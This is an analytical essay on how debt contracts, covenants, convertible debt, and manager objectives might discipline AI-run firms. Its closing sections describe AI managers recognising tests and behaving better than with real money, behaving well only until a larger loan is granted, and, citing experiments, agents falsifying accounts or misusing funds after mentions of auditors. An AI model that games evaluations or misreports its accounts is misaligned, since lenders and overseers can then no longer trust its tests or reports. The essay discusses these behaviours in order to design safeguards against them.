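Insurers and lenders can usually rely on different firms failing at different times, but this may be less true of firms run by the same AI model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading decisions each. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest across models. The more capable two models were, the more similar the rest of their trading was. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, although seven models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

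If N agents each have the same variance σ² in this remaining behaviour, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding more agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even a very large group would have kept about half the risk.

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. When Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market with accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of models among the traders rose. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than it appeared. When only language models traded, the gap between price and true value reached five to seven times its baseline level.

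The experiment suggests how indebted firms might default together, but it involved one asset and no debt, so it does not show that they would. Suppose a false sales forecast leads a hundred AI managers to buy too much of the same product, and each firm ends the year with 90 instead of 110. Every firm that owes more than 90 defaults. Buying models from different developers might not prevent this if the models all rely on the forecast.

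However, firms that make the same choice do not always suffer losses at the same time. If a hundred AI-run shops all neglect their wiring, fires will still start at different times. But if they all use payment software with the same security flaw, one attacker could rob their customers in a single night.

Whether accidents are independent or share a cause matters most to whoever has promised to pay the victims. Suppose 100 firms each have a 10 per cent chance a year of causing 500 of harm. An insurer expects ten accidents a year. If they are independent, reserves of 10,000, enough to cover twenty accidents, will fall short less than once in a thousand years. If one shared flaw causes them all, there is a 10 per cent chance each year of 100 accidents and claims of 50,000. An insurer with 10,000 could then pay only a fifth of what it owed and would itself be judgment-proof.

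## Whether lenders and contracts can prevent the damage

Unlike accident victims, lenders can set conditions before they lend. When the three-project firm owes 80, its owners gain 18 by switching from the safe project to the gamble. The same debt deters a manager that values control from choosing the wasteful project. A good remedy would remove the owners' gain from gambling but keep the debt, which deters waste.

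### Covenants and inspections

In *On financial contracting*, Smith and Warner (1979) examined how lenders write debt contracts to control their conflict with shareholders. A covenant might cap dividends, forbid further borrowing or require the firm to keep a minimum amount of cash. If the firm breaks a covenant, the lender can usually demand early repayment.

The threat works only if the lender notices in time. Suppose the owners have promised to choose the safe project, and the lender has a probability q of discovering a switch while the firm still has its 100 in cash. If it does, it takes back its 80 and the owners keep 20. If it doesn't, the gamble goes ahead and is worth 48 to them. They keep their promise when

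20q + 48(1 − q) < 30

q > 0.64

A lender that inspects the firm every three months, on dates the manager cannot predict, has a one-in-three chance of catching a gamble that takes a month. The owners would try the gamble at those odds. If an AI manager could place the bet and learn the result within a day, the lender's chance of catching it would be about one in ninety.

However, a lender can read an AI manager's records in full and check each payment as it happens. It could also have the bank hold any large payment for a day. Kolt's doubts about monitoring matter less here, because a lender doesn't need to interpret a payment to block it. A manager could still get around a limit on large payments by splitting one big bet into small orders. The lender should also take its figures from the bank, since the agents that Lu and colleagues tested falsified the accounts they were asked to prepare.

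A covenant covers only the risks its drafters thought of. Chen and Duchin (2019), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, studied 122 oil and gas companies around the fall in oil prices in 2014. Like Gilje, they found that indebted companies did not drill riskier wells. But companies with high short-term liabilities moved money into corporate bonds, shares and mortgage-backed securities. These and other risky holdings rose from 21 per cent of those companies' financial assets in 2013 to 33 per cent in 2016. Covenants typically restrict real investment and payouts but not financial investments, which companies often report as part of their cash.

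Risky holdings grew only from 2.2 to 4.8 per cent of these companies' total assets, and corporate bonds carry modest risk. The study is therefore better evidence that companies shift risk into investments their covenants don't restrict than that this ruins lenders. An AI manager that can quickly compare thousands of permitted investments might find gaps in covenants more easily than a finance department.

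Collateral, meaning assets the lender can seize, appeared to help. Among companies with high short-term liabilities, the risky share of financial assets rose from 27 to 46 per cent at those with few physical assets. At those with many, it rose from 16 to 21 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A shop that owns little except snacks and cash has less collateral to offer. Borrowers have also moved collateral out of creditors' reach, according to an article summarised by the LSTA, the American loan market's trade association.

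Strict covenants can also block good projects. The better risky project, which returns 200 with probability 0.7, is worth 30 more than the safe one, but a covenant that allowed only safe projects would forbid it. The lender could waive the covenant in exchange for a larger promised repayment. With a 70 per cent chance of success, a promise of about 114 would be worth 80 to the lender, and the owners would still expect 60, twice what the safe project gives them. But the lender must be able to tell a 70 per cent chance of success from a 40 per cent one, because at 40 per cent the same promise is worth only 46. Access to the manager's data would help the lender estimate the chance of success.

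Lenders do not always use their powers. *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* reports that banks sometimes respond to a borrower's distress by shifting from the usual limits on debt and interest costs to more specific covenants, without monitoring the borrower more strictly overall.

### Loans that fall due soon

A short-term loan gives the lender regular chances to stop lending, and the oil companies in Gilje's study that had such loans were among those that cut their risk the most. But Chen and Duchin found more financial risk-taking among companies with high short-term liabilities. They suggest that a firm with a payment due soon has reason to gamble because it needs money, or better-looking results, before it refinances. They cite Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, who took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won enough to keep it running for another week.

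Gilje studied drilling, which is slow and visible, whereas Chen and Duchin studied financial investments, which can pay off quickly. Chen and Duchin's measure of short-term debt also includes everything the firm must pay within a year, such as suppliers' bills, and suppliers are less likely than a bank to watch what a company does with its cash. A short maturity is therefore more likely to make a manager careful if the lender also monitors the manager and is willing to renew a sound loan.

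Both conditions matter for an AI manager. Weekly debt renewals would not stop it from making a bet that lasts an afternoon. They could also prompt it to make such a bet, because many of the models that Lee and colleagues tested raised their bets after losing.

### Giving creditors a share of the winnings

Convertible debt lets creditors exchange what they are owed for shares in the firm. Jensen and Meckling suggested it as a remedy for risk-shifting, and Richard Green worked out the argument in 1984. Creditors will convert if a gamble succeeds, so the owners must share the winnings and have less reason to gamble.

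Suppose the firm owes 80 and its creditors can convert this debt into a fraction c of the shares. If the gamble succeeds, the firm is worth 200, and converting is worthwhile if 200c is more than 80, or c is more than 40 per cent. The owners then keep (1 − c) × 200. They expect 30 from the safe project, so they prefer it when

0.4 × (1 − c) × 200 < 30

80(1 − c) < 30

c > 0.625

The owners no longer gain from gambling if creditors can convert their debt into more than 62.5 per cent of the shares. At 65 per cent, for example, the owners would expect 28 from the gamble but get 30 from the safe project. After the safe project, creditors would take their 80 in cash, because 65 per cent of 110 is only 71.5. If their share were above 72.7 per cent, they would convert after the safe project too, and the owners would get less than 30.

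Convertible debt would still discipline the manager, because the wasteful project returns only 60, so the firm would default and the manager would lose control. The lenders also do not have to identify each gamble in advance. A 0.1 chance of 800 has the same average return as the original gamble, so the owners would also refuse it at any conversion share above 62.5 per cent.

But convertible debt works less well against small gambles. The owners still prefer the hazardous strategy that returns 115 with probability 0.9 when creditors can convert their debt into 65 per cent of the shares. If the strategy succeeds, creditors take their 80 rather than convert, because 65 per cent of 115 is only about 75, and the owners keep all of the extra 5. The owners prefer the safe project only if the conversion share exceeds 71 per cent.

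The share that creditors need also depends on the firm's prospects. If the safe project's return fell to 100, the owners would expect 20 from it, and creditors would need the right to more than 75 per cent of the shares. A contract signed a year earlier might offer them too little. François, Hübner and Papageorgiou (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Risk-Shifting Incentives with Convertible Debt*, note that Green proved his result for a single period. In later work, François and others found that it does not necessarily hold over several periods.

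In *Convertible Debt and Shareholder Incentives*, Dorion, François and colleagues (2014) estimated the size of the effect for American firms with convertible debt from 1984 to 2010. In their option model, raising the volatility of a firm's assets by 5 per cent would increase the value of its shares by nearly 2 per cent on average, compared with 2.6 per cent without the convertible debt. Most firms had little to gain either way, but for one in a hundred the gain exceeded 25 per cent.

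These figures measure the incentive to take risk, not what managers did. Dorion and colleagues also found that firms with more to gain from risk were more likely to issue convertible debt, and that business risk fell after they issued it and stayed lower. This supports the theory, although firms that already planned to become safer might also choose convertible debt. An earlier study they cite found that total risk rose among firms that issued convertible debt between 1979 and 1990.

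Convertible debt can also discourage investment. *Convertible Debt And Investment Incentives* (Harikumar, Kadapakkam and Singer, 1994) found that, when a firm cannot freely pay dividends, convertible debt reduces overinvestment but worsens underinvestment if the firm's existing assets are valuable. If the firm with assets worth 100 or 20 had ordinary debt of 80, its owners would pay 10 for an improvement that returned 28 in the good case, because their average gain would be 14. If creditors could convert the debt into 70 per cent of the shares, they would do so when the improvement paid off, and the owners' average gain would fall to 9.2, less than the cost. Dorion and colleagues cite a model by Lyandres and Zhdanov in which convertible debt makes underinvestment less severe, so the effect depends on the firm and the terms.

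The wording of an AI manager's objective matters. Suppose the owners tell it to maximise "the value of the company's shares". If a gamble succeeded, the creditors would exchange their debt for shares, and all the shares together would be worth 200. An agent that included the creditors' new shares would value the gamble at 80 on average and the safe project at 30, so it would gamble. To prevent this, the objective would need to be the value of each existing share.

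### Letting new lenders collect first

One remedy for debt overhang is to fund the investment with a loan from a new lender who collects before the existing ones.

The firm that owes 80, with assets worth 100 or 20, can spend 10 on a safe project that returns 14. It can also spend 10 on a bad project that returns 18 in the good case and nothing in the bad case, for an average of 9. The table shows what each project brings the owners and the old creditors if a new lender supplies the 10 and charges just enough to break even.

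| Rank of the new loan | Owners, safe project | Old creditors, safe project | Owners, bad project | Old creditors, bad project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the old debt | −3.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Equal to the old debt | −0.4 | 4.4 | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Ahead of the old debt | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 |

If the new lender ranks ahead of the old creditors, the owners accept the safe project, and the old creditors also gain. But the owners then gain even more from the bad project, at the old creditors' expense. If the new lender and old creditors rank equally, the owners make the worst choices, refusing the safe project and accepting the bad one.

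Hackbarth and Mauer (2009), in *Optimal Priority Structure, Capital Structure, and Investment*, looked for a ranking between these extremes. In their model, a firm can choose when to pay for a single expansion. As Perla and colleagues also found, the ranking of new lenders determines whether owners invest too little or too much, which here means expanding too late or too soon. In the model, the best contract almost eliminates this distortion by giving the old debt just enough priority to discourage owners from diluting it and leaving the rest for new lenders.

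Such a compromise, with part of the new lender's claim ranking ahead of the old debt and the rest behind it, does not work for the two projects in the table. The owners accept the safe project only if more than 6 of the claim ranks ahead, but they accept the bad one if more than 2 does, so any split that leads them to accept the safe project also leads them to accept the bad one. The firm in Hackbarth and Mauer's model chooses when to make one investment, whereas an AI manager may have hundreds to choose from.

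The old creditors could instead have the right to approve or refuse each new loan that would rank ahead of theirs. They gain 2 from the safe project and lose 5 from the bad one, so they would approve a loan for the first and refuse one for the second if they could tell the projects apart. A single bank with access to an AI manager's data might decide within minutes, but dozens of suppliers would find it harder to agree.

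Creditors can also reduce the debt. The firm's debt is worth 50 on average and its shares are worth 10, so creditors could exchange all their debt for five-sixths of the shares without either side losing. The firm could then sell new shares to pay for the safe project, and all its owners would benefit. But without debt, the manager would no longer face the threat of default, so a manager that values control might return to wasteful projects. A partial reduction has a similar drawback, because the owners refuse the safe project unless the debt is 28 or less, and a debt that low might leave a manager plenty of room for waste.

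### Paying managers partly in debt

Another approach is to give the manager a claim that loses value when creditors lose money. Suppose the manager holds a fraction a of the equity and a fraction b of the debt. At a debt of 80, it expects 30a + 80b from the safe project and 48a + 32b from the gamble. It prefers the safe project when

48b > 18a

b > 0.375a

A manager with a tenth of the equity would therefore need just under 4 per cent of the debt.

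Edmans and Liu (2011) argued in *Inside Debt* that giving the manager some of the firm's debt works better than a bonus paid only if the firm stays solvent, because the manager then also cares how much the firm is worth in bankruptcy. The difference is greatest when default is almost certain. At a debt of 120, a manager with a solvency bonus would receive it only if the gamble succeeded. A manager with a tenth of both the debt and the equity would expect 11 from the safe project and 8 from the gamble, so it would choose the safe project.

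Equal shares of debt and equity make a manager care about the firm's total value. But Edmans and Liu found that equal shares are usually inefficient, because a larger share of the equity encourages the manager to work harder. In the example, giving the manager a larger share of the equity has no drawback at a debt of 80, since its share of the debt can be much smaller than its share of the equity.

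Many chief executives already hold debt in their own firms. *Inside Debt*, Small's (2010) summary of Edmans and Liu's argument, explains that American disclosure rules introduced in 2007 revealed large pensions and deferred pay that firms owed their chief executives. Some executives held more debt than equity in their firms.

The terms of executives' debt claims affect whether those claims protect lenders. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* found that lenders accepted lower yields when executives could withdraw their claims only after the firm was due to repay its outside debt. An executive who can collect first has little reason to care what lenders recover. *Abandon ship* found that managers tend to loosen the link between their debt claims and the company's stock in bad times, and that those who do so take more risk. This means the protection can weaken when lenders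 need it.

### Writing creditors into the objective

Owners can instruct an AI manager to maximise the total that owners and creditors receive, so it does not need a pension to take creditors into account. With that instruction, it would score the safe project at 110 and the gamble at 80, however much debt the firm has.

The instruction can work even if the AI manager doesn't follow it exactly. Suppose the manager counts each unit that creditors recover as w units for the owners. At a debt of 80, it chooses the safe project if w is above 0.375, the same minimum ratio as for the human manager's debt and equity holdings. With w at 0.5, it would choose the safe project at any debt below 100.

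However, an owner could lower w after borrowing by editing a sentence in the instructions. *Abandon ship* describes a similar change, but one made by the manager. The loan contract could require the lender's consent before anyone changes the instructions or the model. The lender would need its own way to check, such as a copy of the instructions held by the company that hosts the model. The objective also leaves out people who are neither owners nor creditors, so minimum capital or insurance would still matter for accidents.

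A more basic objection is that anyone able to set an AI manager's aims this precisely would not need debt to discipline it, because they could tell it not to waste money. Debt would then add only side effects, and the elaborate contract would serve only to fix them.

This is right if the instruction always works, but an owner cannot be sure that it will, and debt can insure against some failures. Suppose the owner tells the manager to maximise the firm's total value, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the manager will instead value control and a 5 per cent chance that it will serve only the owners. Without debt, a manager that values control takes the wasteful project, which costs 5 on average (10 per cent of 50). With a debt of 80, the threat of default prevents this, but a manager that serves only the owners gambles. That costs 1.5 on average (5 per cent of 30), which is less than 5,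 so the debt is worth having.

If the two probabilities were reversed, the owner would do better without debt, with an average loss of 2.5 instead of 3. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest when failed training is likely to produce an agent that pursues growth for its own sake, and weak when it is likely to produce one that takes "serve the owners" too literally.

### Directors' duties to creditors

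Lenders may get some protection from the law even when the contract gives them none. Lawyers and the business press took the 1991 Credit Lyonnais ruling to mean that directors of a Delaware firm had to consider creditors' interests before the firm became insolvent.

Becker and Strömberg (2012), in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts*, used the ruling as a natural experiment, comparing public firms incorporated in Delaware with firms incorporated elsewhere from three years before it to three years after. Among firms closer to default, the Delaware firms raised their capital spending by 0.48 per cent of assets relative to the others, or about 7 per cent of average capital spending. Their new share issues also rose, by 0.89 per cent of assets. Both changes suggest less debt overhang. The volatility of their return on assets fell by about a ninth of its average, which suggests less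 risk-shifting.

Lenders seem to have relied more on the new duty and less on contracts. The proportion of new Delaware bonds with any covenants fell about 11 percentage points relative to other bonds, and Delaware firms borrowed slightly more. Shares in Delaware firms rose 0.6 per cent more than other shares on announcement day and about 2 per cent more over five trading days. A duty to creditors can make owners better off if owners bear the cost of creditors' distrust in advance.

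The evidence on risk is weaker than the evidence on investment. The fall in volatility disappeared under two of the four definitions of distress. Volatility also rose among Delaware firms far from default, and Becker and Strömberg could not explain why. They found no change in interest costs, though their measure was rough.

Delaware courts partly reversed the change in 2004 and 2007. Creditors lost the extra right to sue that the first ruling had seemed to give them, but directors kept a defence against shareholders who accused them of being too cautious.

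That defence helps a human director who wants to refuse a gamble. An AI manager does not fear a lawsuit, so a legal defence would not make it more cautious. The duty would have to be part of its instructions, and a person would have to be responsible for them. Kolt explains that American common law defines agency as a consensual relationship between two persons, a definition that software does not obviously fit. He argues that governing AI agents will require new legal and technical infrastructure.

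For a shop like Andon Market, the people who oversee the AI could have the duty to tell it to maximise the firm's total value once default becomes a real risk, and a court could examine whether they had done so. If a company's human members have all withdrawn, there might be no person for the court to question.

A duty to creditors that began only near insolvency would also come too late to prevent the gamble in the example. The owners prefer to gamble once the debt passes 50, when the firm has 100 in cash and looks healthy. A firm run by an AI manager can also go from comfortably solvent to insolvent in an afternoon, so it would be safer for the manager's instructions to include creditors' interests from the day the firm borrows.

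### Testing the manager before lending

Before approving a loan, a bank could put an AI manager through a hundred simulated bankruptcies, which it cannot do with a human chief executive. It could copy the shop's recent records, lower the cash balance until the next rent payment looked impossible, and see what the manager did. Bank of Bots judges borrowers by their past payments, but these reveal little about how a borrower would act in that situation if it has never been short of money.

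If the manager never gambled in a hundred tests, a lender could be 95 per cent confident that it gambles in no more than about 3 per cent of similar situations. At a debt of 80, switching to the gamble costs the lender 48 on average, so the expected loss in such a situation would be at most about 1.4, which the lender could charge for. The tests would cost too much for a loan of a few thousand dollars, but lenders could share the cost if many shops used the same model with similar instructions.

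The calculation assumes that the manager behaves the same in the test as in the shop. A capable model might recognise the test, perhaps because the suppliers reply too quickly or the crisis is too neat, and behave better than it would with real money. Suppose 20 per cent of AI managers would gamble in real distress, and half of those always recognise a test and behave well. Even unlimited testing would expose only the other half, and one in nine of the managers that passed would still gamble in real distress.

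Recent experiments give lenders reason to doubt that an AI manager will behave as it did in tests. The small models that Lu and colleagues tested in 2026 looked much safer when they had to give a single answer than when they wrote out private thoughts, so a lender's choice of test format could hide a danger. In the Bank of Italy's test, most models misused customers' money more often after a mention of auditors. A model that responds to hints about who is watching may also respond to signs that it is being tested, though neither experiment shows how often this happens.

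Lenders could make it harder for the manager to recognize a test by using real records and hiding the important choice among routine orders. They could also start with a small loan and compare the manager's real decisions with its decisions in the tests. A large difference would be a warning, but close agreement would be reassuring only if the shop had been short of cash during the loan. Even then, a manager that wanted a larger loan would have a reason to behave well until it got one.

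Replacing an AI manager's model or changing one sentence in its instructions can greatly alter its behaviour, so a test result applies only to the version tested. A loan contract could therefore require a new test whenever the model or its instructions change, and allow the lender to freeze further borrowing until the manager passes.
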